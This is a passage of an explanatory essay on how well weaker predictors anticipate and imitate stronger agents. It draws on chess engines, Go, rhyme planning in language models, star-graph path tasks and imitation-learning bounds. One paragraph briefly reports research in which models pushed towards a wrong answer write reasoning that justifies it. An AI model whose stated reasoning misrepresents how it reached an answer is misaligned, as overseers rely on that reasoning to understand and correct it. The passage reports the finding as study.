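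This suggests that a compressed player is most likely to go wrong on unusual moves. A typical move resembles many that the teacher has already worked out, while a sound sacrifice may look like the many bad sacrifices that the network has learned to avoid. Search can correct the error, and Leela solves the forgotten puzzles when given enough of it. Leela's full program rates more than 550 points above its move network in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, so compression has not made search unnecessary.

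Leela's network and DeepMind's largest are about equally strong without search and have a similar design, so Jenner and colleagues think DeepMind's network might also look ahead. But they tested only Leela's network, and the two were trained differently. DeepMind's network, which was trained on Stockfish's evaluations, might have learned look-ahead, a larger stock of patterns, or some mixture that varies with the position.

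### Choosing the rhyme before the line

Language models usually begin by learning from human writing, not from a search, so they offer a test that is closer to ordinary prediction. Rhyming verse is a convenient test. A model that writes one word at a time could start the second line of a couplet freely and look for a rhyme when it reaches the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and then pick earlier words that lead to it.

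Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, planned a rhyme before writing the line that would end with it. The first line of its couplet was about seeing a carrot and having to "grab it", and the second was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, activations linked to possible rhymes, including "rabbit", appeared at the break between the lines, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead, so the choice of ending influenced the words before it.

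A model that chooses a rhyme before writing the line is like the friend driving to the airport, who has a destination before choosing any of the turns. Nobody programmed the model to do this. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models develop their own strategies in training, and that their developers mostly do not know what these are. Prediction training can favour planning a rhyme for the same reason that it favours working out later moves in chess. A model that has already guessed the rhyme will better predict the words that lead to it.

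The Claude study examined a few cases in detail, so it could not show how common the behaviour is. *What's the plan?* (2026) used simpler methods that work on many models. It altered the models' activations, which changed the rhyme a model went on to write or its answer to a question. It also cites older evidence from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When researchers push such a model towards a wrong answer, it often produces reasoning that justifies that answer. The model must have had the answer before writing the reasoning that supposedly leads to it.

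Neither finding shows planning as complex as a chess game requires. A line of verse is a few words long, many words rhyme with "grab it", and the model can tell from the sound whether its ending works. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also trained on more than prediction, so its planning may not come entirely from learning to predict. But the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model which outputs one word at a time must choose each word without regard to later ones.

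### A graph with one hard choice

Nagarajan and Bachmann found a simple task in which step-by-step training failed to produce look-ahead. The task uses a graph, which is a set of numbered points joined by links. The graph is shaped like a star, with several unbranched arms running outwards from a central point. The model receives a shuffled list of all the links, along with the numbers of the centre and the point at the end of one arm. It must write out the path from the centre to that point.

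A person with a pencil can solve the task easily by starting at the goal, tracing the links back to the centre, and then reversing the path. Going forwards, only the first step is difficult, because the centre has several links and only one leads to the right arm. After that, each point has just one link leading further out.

The models learned from 200,000 random graphs and reached perfect accuracy on them. Two were trained from scratch, a small transformer and a Mamba network, which has a different design. Another was a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path only about as often as random guessing would, which is about 20% of the time with five arms. The numbers on the points and the order of the links changed from graph to graph, so memorizing the training examples did not help.

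The errors came at the first step. When Nagarajan and Bachmann gave a model a randomly chosen first point, it followed that arm almost perfectly to its end, whether or not the arm led to the goal. The model had learned to copy the next link but not to use the goal.

The average loss would reveal little of this. Suppose there are five arms with four points each. If the model guesses the first point, its loss there is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, and its loss on the remaining three points is almost zero, so the average is 0.58 bits per step. If each arm has twenty points, the average falls to 0.12 bits per step, even though the model still goes down the wrong arm four times in five.

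### Why the easy steps spoil the hard one

Teacher forcing means always showing the model the real earlier steps. On the star graph, this lets the model see which arm the path has taken, so it can find each later point by looking up one link. Nagarajan and Bachmann call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's involuntary cues.

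Without the shortcut, a model would have to find the later points from the goal alone, and could learn from them to step backwards along the arm. With the shortcut, it gets them right without learning this, and they soon stop producing a loss. Only the first point still produces one, and it is hard to learn from because finding it takes a whole chain of backward steps. If any step is wrong, the final answer is no better than a guess.

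Nagarajan and Bachmann prove a version of this under certain assumptions. If a solution has l steps and each could be any of C operations, the time needed to learn from the first point alone grows at least as fast as C^l. With ten operations and five steps, there are 100,000 combinations, and only one improves the score. Training by small improvements has trouble here, as it does with hashes, because a partial solution doesn't improve the score. Unlike hashes, which are hard for everybody, the star graph can be solved by an easy method, but training doesn't find it.

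They tested this explanation by changing the training in two ways. First, they asked for the path in reverse, from the goal to the centre. Each step then follows from a single link, so there is no hard first choice, and even models trained from scratch learned the task. Second, they replaced the real earlier steps with a symbol that carried no information, so the model had to work out every point of the path from the graph and the goal. On most graphs this was too hard for the models even to fit the training examples, but on some of the easier ones they also solved new graphs. The models tended to learn the points nearest the goal first and work back towards the centre.

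Writing the path in reverse amounts to writing out the reasoning before the answer. A model can then look ahead in its output, one easy step at a time, instead of doing so inside its layers before it writes the first word. Nagarajan and Bachmann draw this connection, but add that it is less clear what the equivalent would be for something like a novel, where nobody has written down the author's plan.

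Follow-up work has mostly accepted the failure and looked more closely at its cause. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) re-examined the Clever Hans explanation. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) starts from the finding that ordinary next-token models can represent a solution, which left open whether step-by-step training could find it. It argues that the easy steps supply too much supervision of the wrong kind, which drowns out the one step that matters, and proposes training methods that avoid this. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) adds that in use the model no longer has the real first step to follow, so it has to build on its own bad guess, and its errors can cascade.

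Leela did learn look-ahead from being scored on one move at a time, probably for two reasons that don't apply to the star graph. First, its training input never includes the later moves of a line when it has to predict an earlier one, so every position is like the hard first step and it can't learn a shortcut instead. Second, chess rewards partial progress. A network that sees one move ahead picks better moves than one that sees none, and one that sees two moves ahead does better still. The star graph gives no such partial credit because its arms have a fixed length. This explanation is an inference from the two experiments. It could be tested directly by training models on star graphs with a mixture of short and long arms and checking whether they learn to work backwards.

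Human text probably contains both kinds of case. Nagarajan and Bachmann conjecture that a model trained on novels would learn to resolve a conflict from the backstory it has just read, but would never learn that the author had to invent the backstory with the conflict in mind. The rhyme result counts against the strongest form of this worry. But a rhyme is only a few words away, and a model can easily learn from many short examples how it affects the words before it. This is harder to learn for a plot that runs for hundreds of pages.

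### Look-ahead without a clear goal

These experiments weaken the contrast between learning strong moves and learning to plan. Leela's network plays without a search program, yet it has learned a limited look-ahead, and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose how a line would end before writing it. A predictor may therefore learn part of the agent's reasoning even though training scored only the next step. It may also miss that reasoning completely, as on the star graph, and still have a low average loss. To tell which has happened, researchers have to test the model on cases where a shortcut and a plan would lead to different steps.

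Such a network may not have a goal, since being good at predicting an agent doesn't give it the agent's goals. Jenner and colleagues suggest that training may lead to learned optimization, in which the network itself searches for ways to reach some objective, and that networks like Leela could be used to study the risks. Their experiments show that the network uses a future move to choose its current one, but they don't show that it would pursue a win by other means if its usual methods stopped working.

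The forgotten puzzles are a reason to be careful about inferring a goal from look-ahead. Leela has a second output that predicts who will win, and in 97% of those puzzles it rated the player's chances higher after the right move than after the move the network chose. Part of the network could identify the better position, while the part that selects moves favoured safer ones. A player that was simply trying to win would have played the move with the higher rating. It seems more accurate to say that the network has learned several habits that usually lead to winning, including looking ahead, and that training had not made them consistent in positions outside the training data.

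## How well weaker predictors anticipate stronger agents

Researchers can measure how often a weaker player would have guessed a strong chess program's moves. They take positions from the player's games and calculate the match rate, the share of positions in which the player chose the move that the program, or engine, rates best. A player who guessed the engine's moves by looking for the best move they could find, as Yudkowsky would guess Kasparov's, would be right at the same rate, because each guess would be the move they chose in the game.

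*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports how often different versions of Leela chose the same move as human players. One strong version matched 40% of the moves made by players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900 alike, and the highest rate for any version was 46%. A random guess among 35 legal moves would match about 3% of the time, so even weak players would predict many of Leela's moves. But prediction doesn't always improve with strength. A player rated 1900 should score about 0.99 per game against one rated 1100, yet the two would have predicted that strong version of Leela equally often.

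Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has measured match rates over a much wider range of ratings. FIDE, the international chess federation, uses his system to look for cheats, whose moves agree with an engine's more often than their ratings would suggest. The method goes back to *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, in which Regan and Haworth estimated playing strength from the quality of the moves instead of the results of the games. They used engines far enough ahead of the best humans to serve as an almost all-knowing guide. In his lecture notes, *CSE702 Week 3*, Regan plots the match rate against ratings for games from 2010 to 2019 and finds a curve, not the straight line he had long assumed.

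The match rate tracks skill over a wide range of players but may barely change within part of that range. It is only a rough measure of prediction. People who set out to predict an engine might learn its habits and do better than their own play suggests. The positions also come from games that people played, while an engine might steer towards positions where its choices are harder to guess.

### What goes into a match

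Matching the engine's move sometimes takes almost no skill. If a player has only one legal move, or can recapture after losing a queen, nearly everybody chooses the engine's move. Players make such moves quickly, so the time they spend roughly separates easy positions from hard ones. Regan (2025), in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, used this method on two groups at 2024 world championships: players rated 2000 to 2200 at a senior team event, and children in the under-8 sections, whose average rating was 1596. The table shows the rating that matches the quality of their moves.

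| Time spent on the move | Seniors | Children |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 seconds | 3235 | 2860 |
| At most 30 seconds | 2860 | 2170 |
| 5 to 10 minutes | 1460 | 650 |
| 10 to 15 minutes | 1235 | 465 |

When the children moved within ten seconds, their moves were about as good as a world champion's usually are. The figures for children are uncertain, with a margin of 565 points either way in the last row, but the pattern is the same in both groups. Regan calls long thinking a bad sign. Presumably people think for a long time when the position is hard, and often still go wrong.

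Memorised openings also raise the match rate. Players learn long sequences of good opening moves, many of them from engines, so a match there may reflect only memory. Partly for this reason, Regan starts counting at the ninth turn. Memorised openings don't explain the quick moves in the table, though, because the seniors' moves within ten seconds still came out at 3220 when he counted only from the sixteenth turn.

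Near-equal choices have the opposite effect, because a player can miss the engine's move and lose nothing. Regan (2016), in *Four Data Science Curveballs*, reports that the engine gives its two best moves exactly the same value in 8–10% of positions. A plain match rate counts playing the second move as a failure, so Regan also uses a measure that credits any move tied for best.

When people played one of two moves that the engine valued equally, they chose the one it listed first 57–59% of the time. Regan traced this to how engines search. An engine looks a few moves ahead, sorts the moves by value, then looks further and sorts them again. A move overtakes another only if its value becomes strictly higher, so the first of two tied moves has usually looked better at shallower depths. People seem to favor the moves that look better in a shallow search.

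### How the match rate depends on the position

Regan's model turns a player's skill into a probability for each move. University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 5* (2025), another set of his lecture notes, gives the equation he used from 2011 to 2019. If p₁ is the probability of the best move and δ is how much worse another move is, that other move has probability

p = p₁^E, where E = exp((δ/s)^c).

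The number s measures the player's sensitivity to small differences, and lower values are better. The number c measures consistency in avoiding big mistakes, and higher values are better. The probabilities of all legal moves must add to 1, which determines p₁.

For the players at a strong tournament in Montreal in 1979, Regan estimated s = 0.041 and c = 0.385. Suppose one of them faces a position with only two sensible moves. If the moves are equally good, p₁ is 50%. If the second is worse by 0.04 pawns, p₁ is about 67%, and if it is worse by 0.4 pawns, p₁ is about 85%. A match rate is the average of many such probabilities, so it depends on the mixture of positions as well as on the player's skill.

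Besides the size of the difference, it matters how much calculation a move takes, since some good moves look bad until somebody works out what follows. Regan measured how much the value of the best move rose as the engine searched deeper. Players rated above 2700, who are among the best in the world, found the best move 70% of the time when its value hardly rose, but only 30% of the time when it rose the most. If prediction takes strength, a weaker predictor should do worst on the steps that took the most calculation, as these players did.

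### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) at Oxford and Google DeepMind tested some of the world's best chess players on moves that are even harder to foresee. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they wanted to find out whether AlphaZero has chess knowledge that people lack, and whether people can learn it.

The researchers looked for concepts in the activations of AlphaZero's network. When AlphaZero searches, it compares a line of play it prefers with lines it rejects. The researchers treated a direction in the activations as a concept if it was stronger along the preferred line than along the others. To focus on late and difficult learning, they used positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

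The researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions and trained it on examples of the concept. If it did not improve on new examples, they dropped the concept. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because those fitted human games at least as well as AlphaZero's.

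Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took part in three steps:

1. Each solved a set of puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, but with no explanation and no name for the concept.
3. They solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

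| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

(The paper's stated gain for the fourth player fits 7 of 16, which would change the total only slightly.)

One puzzle illustrates what they missed. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, then retreated to e3 when Black attacked it with a pawn. This seemed to waste a move, but it drew Black's pawn to h6, which weakened the king's defences. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out ahead, a sacrifice that loses if the pawn is still on its original square.

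The 25% is not directly comparable with the match rates from ordinary games, because the researchers chose positions that even a slightly weaker AlphaZero got wrong. But agreement can fall that low in positions where the stronger agent's extra strength matters, even for people who rank in the top 0.004% of tournament players.

The improvement is harder to interpret. Schut and colleagues report that scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. They give a standard error of 0.12, but since a player can gain only a whole number of puzzles, those counts seem to require a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice 0.3. However, there were only four players, and no grandmasters took both tests without the teaching in between, so the second set of puzzles may just have been easier.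 Schut and colleagues also point out that seeing AlphaZero's answers may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. They call the result a proof of concept.

If the improvement is real, part of the gap was knowledge that a strong player can learn from a dozen or so examples without AlphaZero's speed. The players still missed about half of the new puzzles, and the study doesn't show whether more examples would have closed the rest of the gap.

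### Move 37

The best-known surprise of this kind came in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo included a network that had first learned to predict the moves in a large collection of human games. By DeepMind's account, this network put the chance that a human would play AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game at about one in 10,000. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo won the game.

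A probability of one in 10,000 corresponds to a loss of 13.3 bits. If a predictor averages 2 bits per move over a hundred moves, one such surprise adds only about 0.1 bits to its average. The network estimated what a human would do, and a human would probably not have played the move, so its estimate may have been right. But it would have been a poor predictor of AlphaGo when AlphaGo's play differed most from a human's.

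Commentators also had trouble judging who was ahead. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, noted that professionals who analysed the first two games thought the play had gone Lee's way at first and then turned. He suspected that it had never gone Lee's way, and that Lee's chances had shrunk steadily while the board looked even. AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning regardless of the margin, so the visible lead in territory that human players expect from a strong opponent was a poor guide to who was ahead.

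Yudkowsky wrote the essay after the second game and posted it during the third. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, in which some of its strange moves were plainly bad. He added a note saying that this partly invalidated what he had written. He described AlphaGo as playing mostly "stupid" moves that were too clever for people to understand, along with a few that really were stupid. An observer who had learned from move 37 in the second game to trust every odd move would have been wrong in the fourth.

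### A small model drafting for a large one

With language models, we can measure agreement by comparing whole probability distributions instead of single choices. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and a large, slow model checks them. The large model can check several tokens in about the time it takes to generate one, so the pair generates text faster than the large model alone.

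Write q(x) for the small model's probability of token x and p(x) for the large model's. The rule for each drafted token is:

1. If p(x) is at least q(x), accept the token.
2. Otherwise, accept it with probability p(x)/q(x).
3. After a rejection, draw a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives more probability than the small one does, in proportion to the difference.

The chance that the small model drafts x and the large model accepts it is q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals the smaller of p(x) and q(x). Add this up over all tokens and you get the acceptance rate. Here is an invented example with three possible tokens:

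| Token | Large model | Small model | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "a" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| "his" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The large model rejects half of the drafts of "a" and no others. These are 20% of all drafts, so the acceptance rate is 80%. Each replacement is "the", so "the" appears 0.5 + 0.2 = 70% of the time, the same rate as if the large model had written the text alone.

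An acceptance rate differs from a match rate. Two copies of the same model have an acceptance rate of 100%, but if each drew its own token from the large model's probabilities above, the tokens would match only 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54% of the time. For a model that spreads its probabilities, acceptance is the fairer measure because variety in the text itself doesn't lower it.

Speculative decoding saves time only when the large model accepts most of the small model's tokens. If the small model drafts four tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance, one pass of the large model produces 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 ≈ 3.4 tokens on average. At 20% it produces 1.25, which would hardly make up for the time spent drafting. Developers use the method widely, so small models must often come close to the probabilities of much larger ones. This supports the view that a weaker predictor can foresee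 most of a stronger one's steps.

But the large model corrects the text after every rejection, so the small model always resumes from text the large model could have written. As with the scorer in the ten-decision game, this doesn't show what would happen if the weaker predictor had to continue from its own mistakes.

### The few steps that decide the result

Much of any text is easy to predict, such as the end of a familiar name or the bracket that closes a formula. These tokens raise the average and tell you little about whether a solution will be right. Suppose a large model writes a correct 200-token solution in which four tokens are decisive, meaning that any other choice there ruins the answer. It gives each of those four nearly 100%, so the acceptance rate there is simply the small model's probability for the right token. Compare two small models, and suppose that disagreements on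 the other 196 tokens affect only the wording:

| | Acceptance on 196 ordinary tokens | Acceptance on 4 decisive tokens | Average | Chance of getting all 4 right alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 30% | 94% | 0.8% |
| Model B | 85% | 90% | 85% | 66% |

Model A agrees with the large model more often but almost never solves the problem. Log loss doesn't show this fault clearly either, because Model A's losses on the four tokens total about 7 bits, which averages out to 0.03 bits per token over the whole solution.

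These numbers are invented, but the star graph in Nagarajan and Bachmann's experiments has exactly one decisive token, the first step, and their models got it wrong about four times in five. In a factoring problem, the decisive tokens are the digits of the answer, and a small model could match a large one on every word before them.

Chess has the same structure. In his lecture notes, Regan considers a weak player with a 5% chance of making a losing blunder on any move. The chance that this player gets through thirty moves without one is only about 21%. Regan suggests that a thousand such players voting on each move might do much better, since the 50 who blunder would be outvoted by the other 950. He has not tested this, but his data show that, in several hundred positions with at least five good moves, players rated below 1550 still chose the engine's best move more often than any other.

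The moves that separate strong players from weak ones appear to be rare. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) call a puzzle counter-intuitive if strong engines solve it and weak ones don't. Their main criterion is how deep Stockfish has to search before it first finds the solution. In one of their examples, White wins by leaving both rooks undefended and then making a quiet queen move. Only 2.1% of the roughly one million puzzles that Lichess collects in a year met the criterion. The share among ordinary positions must be much smaller, because every puzzle already has one move far better than the rest. A predictor could therefore miss every such move and its match rate would barely fall.

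Even Regan's cheating test, which accounts for how hard each position is, can miss that a player found unusually many hard moves. It adds up the model's probabilities that a player will match the engine, then compares the total with the player's actual number of matches. As *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) points out, the sum discards which positions the player got right. For example, if a player faces 50 easy positions with a 90% chance of a match and 50 hard ones with a 30% chance, the expected total is 45 + 15 = 60. A player who matches the engine on 45 easy positions and 15 hard ones scores 60, and so does one who matches it on 35 easy positions and 25 hard ones. The test treats them alike, though the second player matched the engine on 10 more hard positions.

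A 60% miss rate therefore doesn't show that 60% of an engine's play is beyond a weaker predictor, because many of the wrongly predicted moves are about as good as the engine's. A high acceptance rate doesn't show that weaker predictors do well either, because the few rejections may include every step that mattered. Measurements at individual positions partly support both the copying argument and its critics. Weaker predictors can foresee most ordinary steps without the agent's strength. Their accuracy falls sharply on steps whose value appears only after long calculation, as with the elite players who went from 70% to 30%, and the claim that prediction takes strength holds up much better there.

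A more useful measure would weight each disagreement by how much worse one move is than the other. Regan's notes include a measure that counts a move as a match if it is among the engine's top three and at most half a pawn worse than the best, and he thinks it reflects chess skill better than the plain match rate. Researchers could also test predictors only in positions where a single move keeps the win, and record the probability they give to that move. Feng and colleagues' puzzles would be a good starting point.

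## Whether good step-by-step prediction preserves the result

A model that predicts a strong agent well can play by making the moves it predicts. By the copying argument, a perfect predictor would get the same results as the agent. Real predictors make errors, and in the ten-decision game an error rate of one in five cut the sampled player's wins to 2%. How closely the player matches the agent's results depends on the total prediction error over a whole game, and so on the game's length as well as the accuracy of each prediction.

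### From log loss to win rate

Start with an agent that always makes the same move in the same position. The sampled player repeats one of the agent's games only if it draws the agent's move every time. Its chance of doing so is the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to those moves. Log losses add up as the probabilities multiply, so

chance of repeating the game = exp(−total log loss on that game).

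The formula uses natural logarithms, so it measures loss in nats, each equal to 1.44 bits. In the ten-decision game, the average loss of 0.72 bits per decision is 0.5 nats, or 5 nats over the whole game, and exp(−5) is about 0.7%. The sampled player's average chance of repeating the winning line is higher, at 2%, because the loss differs from game to game. The chance is 10.7% when all ten of your favourite moves are right and 0.04% when four are wrong. The good games raise the average by more than the bad games lower it, so putting the average loss into the formula gives a minimum for the player's chance.

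Only a very good predictor makes that minimum high. If an agent always wins, the total loss must stay below about 0.05 nats to guarantee that the sampled player wins 95% of the time. Over forty moves, the predictor must give the agent's move a probability of about 99.87% every time.

If the agent varies its moves, some of the loss is unavoidable, just as a fair coin costs every forecaster 0.69 nats per toss. What matters then is the excess loss, which is the predictor's loss minus the loss of someone who knew the agent's true probabilities. Excess losses add up over a game in the same way as bits. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns the total into a limit on how far the sampled player's win rate can fall below the agent's:

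fall in win rate ≤ √(total excess loss / 2).

The limit applies if opponents play the same way against the sampled player as they do against the agent. The table compares this limit with the one from the earlier formula for an agent that never varies.

| Excess loss per move, in nats | Total over forty moves | Largest fall, agent that varies | Largest fall, agent that never varies |
|---|---|---|---|
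| 0.0001 | 0.004 | 4 points | 0.4 points |
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 14 points | 4 points |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 45 points | 33 points |
| 0.05 | 2 | 100 points | 86 points |

An agent whose moves vary is riskier to copy because many small errors in the same direction can change the result while adding little loss per move. Suppose a player makes forty moves, attacks or defends with equal probability on each, and wins if it attacks more than twenty times. It wins 44% of its games. A model that gives attacking a probability of 48% instead of 50% has an excess loss of only 0.0008 nats per move, but a player sampled from it wins just 34%. The inequality limits the fall to 13 points here, so the actual fall of 10 is close to the limit.

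Similar limits hold for text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, consider any score between 0 and 1 for a whole text, such as whether a proof is correct. The model's average score can fall below the original writer's by at most the Hellinger distance between their distributions over whole texts, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero when they are the same.

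In practice, a predictor's score isn't enough to work out its excess loss, because the score also includes the variety in how people play. Maia-2's loss is 2 bits, or 1.4 nats, per move. Even if that variety accounted for 95% of the loss, the remaining 0.07 nats per move would add up to 2.8 nats over forty moves, and the inequality would allow any result.

### Why play can turn out better or worse

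Departing from the agent's path often doesn't lose the game, but the limits treat every departure as if it could. At its 63% match rate, for example, Ruoss and colleagues' small action-value network would choose Stockfish's top move forty times in a row only about once in a hundred million attempts, yet it solved most of its puzzles. Similarly, a wrong turn usually delays the friend driving to the airport by only a few minutes.

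The sampled player can also do worse than the measured loss suggests, because the loss comes from positions the agent reached against particular opponents. Against opponents who play differently, the sampled player will reach other positions, and Pinsker's inequality no longer bounds how much worse its results can be than the agent's. For example, a predictor can have a tiny loss on a champion's games but have learned nothing about positions in which the champion's side is a knight down, and the first opponent who sets a trap may put it in such a position.

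The limits also don't cover the greedy player, which can lose even when the predictor is perfect. An expert at rock-paper-scissors plays each option a third of the time. A model that predicts this exactly has no excess loss, and a player that samples from it does as well as the expert. A greedy player always plays the same option, so any opponent who notices will beat it every round.

### How errors grow with length

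Engineers who trained robots and cars by imitation ran into these problems early. A car trained on recordings of a good driver may drift slightly towards the edge of the road. The good driver never drifted, so no recording shows how to steer back, and the car is likely to make more mistakes there.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors can compound, and their upper bound on the damage grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose an imitator errs on one step in a thousand in the situations the expert meets, and the task takes 100 steps. If errors didn't affect later steps, you would expect 0.1 of them per task. In the worst case, the first error puts the imitator in situations it hasn't learned to handle, and every later step goes wrong too. An error at the first step then spoils 100 steps, an error at the second spoils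 99, and so on, which gives about 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or 5 bad steps per task. If the task takes 200 steps, the expected number of isolated errors doubles to 0.2, but the worst case rises to about 20 bad steps.

Prediction errors do less harm in a game with a single result at the end, because the game can be lost only once. If the error rate is one in a thousand per step, the chance of departing from the expert at all in 100 steps is at most 10%. This limit grows in proportion to the game's length, not to its square.

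One remedy is to let the imitator act and ask the expert what they would have done in the situations it reaches. This works well if the expert could take over after any single wrong step and lose little. The imitator then learns how to recover, and the limit on its error grows only in proportion to the number of steps. But the method needs an expert who can answer questions, so a database of old chess games isn't enough.

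Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that plain imitation is better than this history suggests. The older analysis counted the share of steps on which the imitator chose the wrong action. They analysed training with log loss, the method that developers use for language models, and showed that the length of the task can drop out completely. For an expert that never varies, the imitator's shortfall is, with high probability, at most

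8R × ln(2N/δ) / n,

where R is the range of the total score (1 for a game that you win or lose), N is the number of rules the model could have learned, n is the number of complete demonstrations, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Take a million possible rules, 10,000 games and a 1% chance of failure. The shortfall is then at most 1.5 percentage points, whether the games last forty moves or four hundred.

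The proof is about whole games. Until the imitator first departs from the expert, both are in the same positions, so the chance of a departure during a game is the same whichever of them is playing. Minimizing log loss on whole demonstrations keeps that chance small. Long games also make faults easier to detect. An imitator that departs from the expert once in a thousand moves will do so in about 4% of forty-move games, but in a third of four-hundred-move games.

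In the experiments, imitators learned to walk in a physics simulator and to play an Atari game. The gap between their performance and the expert's stayed the same or shrank slightly as the tasks got longer. Text generation tests gave similar but less clear results.

The result requires the model to use the same rule at every step, as a language model does. With a separate rule for each step, the formula would again include the length. If the expert varies its actions, the shortfall may shrink only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it would take four times as many. The proof also assumes that training finds the rule with the lowest loss. On the star graph, training did not find it, although the models could represent a solution.

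### When the model cannot represent the expert

The most important condition here is that the expert's way of acting must be among the rules the model could learn. A predictor weaker than the agent fails this condition by definition. If the agent calculates twenty moves ahead and the network can't, no setting of the network's parameters reproduces the agent's play.

Rohatgi and colleagues studied this case, which they call misspecification, and found that the error can again grow with sequence length. In their examples, some available model is very close to the expert over whole sequences, but training with log loss picks a different one, whose squared Hellinger distance from the expert is larger by a factor that grows with the length. Suppose the best available model has a squared distance of 0.0001, so its results are at most one percentage point worse than the expert's. Over 400 steps,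 the trained model's squared distance could be around 0.04, ignoring constant factors, so its results could be up to 20 points worse.

Training on log loss can pick the wrong model because log loss penalizes some errors out of proportion to their effect on the result. Suppose training can produce only two chess models. One plays exactly like the champion in 999 games out of 1,000 but gives zero probability to a move the champion makes in the remaining game. The other spreads its probabilities loosely over several moves in every position. The first model would win almost as often as the champion, but its log loss is infinite, so training picks the second.

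Better methods exist in theory. Rohatgi and colleagues show that an estimator from the statistics literature keeps the extra error within a constant factor whatever the length, so the demonstrations contain enough information. But the estimator requires an optimisation that is impractical at scale. They also make log loss more robust by smoothing it. However, they prove that for any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, the factor must grow at least in proportion to the length in some cases. They also show that, if a standard assumption in cryptography holds, no efficient method can do much better for a simplified family of language models.

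These are worst cases, and a real model may do much better. But they show that the guarantee in Foster and colleagues' theorem doesn't extend to a weak model imitating a strong agent. Rohatgi and colleagues cite training a small model on a powerful one's output as an example of misspecification.

### AlphaGo's human-trained network

AlphaGo is a well-documented test, because its developers measured both how well a network predicted strong players' moves and how well it played. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues trained the network on about 160,000 games from an online Go server, between players ranked 6 to 9 dan (dan are ranks for strong players, and higher is better). A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves. The network named the expert's move 57.0% of the time in positions it hadn't seen, while the best earlier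 result was 44.4%.

Here is how it played without any look-ahead, on the rating scale of their tournament:

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Human-trained network alone | 1517 |
| Crazy Stone, a commercial program ranked 6 dan | 1929 |
| AlphaGo on one machine, with search | 2890 |
| Fan Hui, the European champion | 2908 |

The network won 8% of its games against Crazy Stone. Silver and colleagues roughly equate 230 rating points with one amateur rank, so the network played at perhaps 3 or 4 dan. That is two or more ranks below the weakest players it had learned from, even though its predictions were the best anyone had produced.

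Better prediction usually went with stronger play in this family of networks, as the view that prediction takes strength implies. The researchers played each version against the network that AlphaGo used in its matches, which had an accuracy of 55.4%. A version with 54.6% accuracy won 36% of its games, and one with 55.9% won 67%. But accuracy was only a rough guide to strength. Two versions with 54.7% accuracy won 30% and 38% of their games, and one with 47.6% still won 25%.

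The researchers then let the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to make the moves from won games more likely. After a day of this training on results, it won more than 80% of its games against the human-trained network, which had spent weeks learning to predict moves. But the human-trained network worked better than the stronger one inside AlphaGo's search. Silver and colleagues attribute this to people choosing among a variety of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrated on one. A network that spreads its probabilities gives the search more moves to examine, and the search can then find the good one.

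AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared it with a network of the same design trained on human games. The human-trained network predicted human moves more accurately, but the self-taught player beat it within its first 24 hours of training. So better prediction shows greater strength only if the players being predicted are strong enough. AlphaGo Zero's network, which learned to predict the choices of its own search, reached an Elo rating of 3055 without look-ahead, close to the 3144 of the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. With search, the same network reached 5185, so the predictor alone was more than 2,000 points weaker than the player it had learned to predict.

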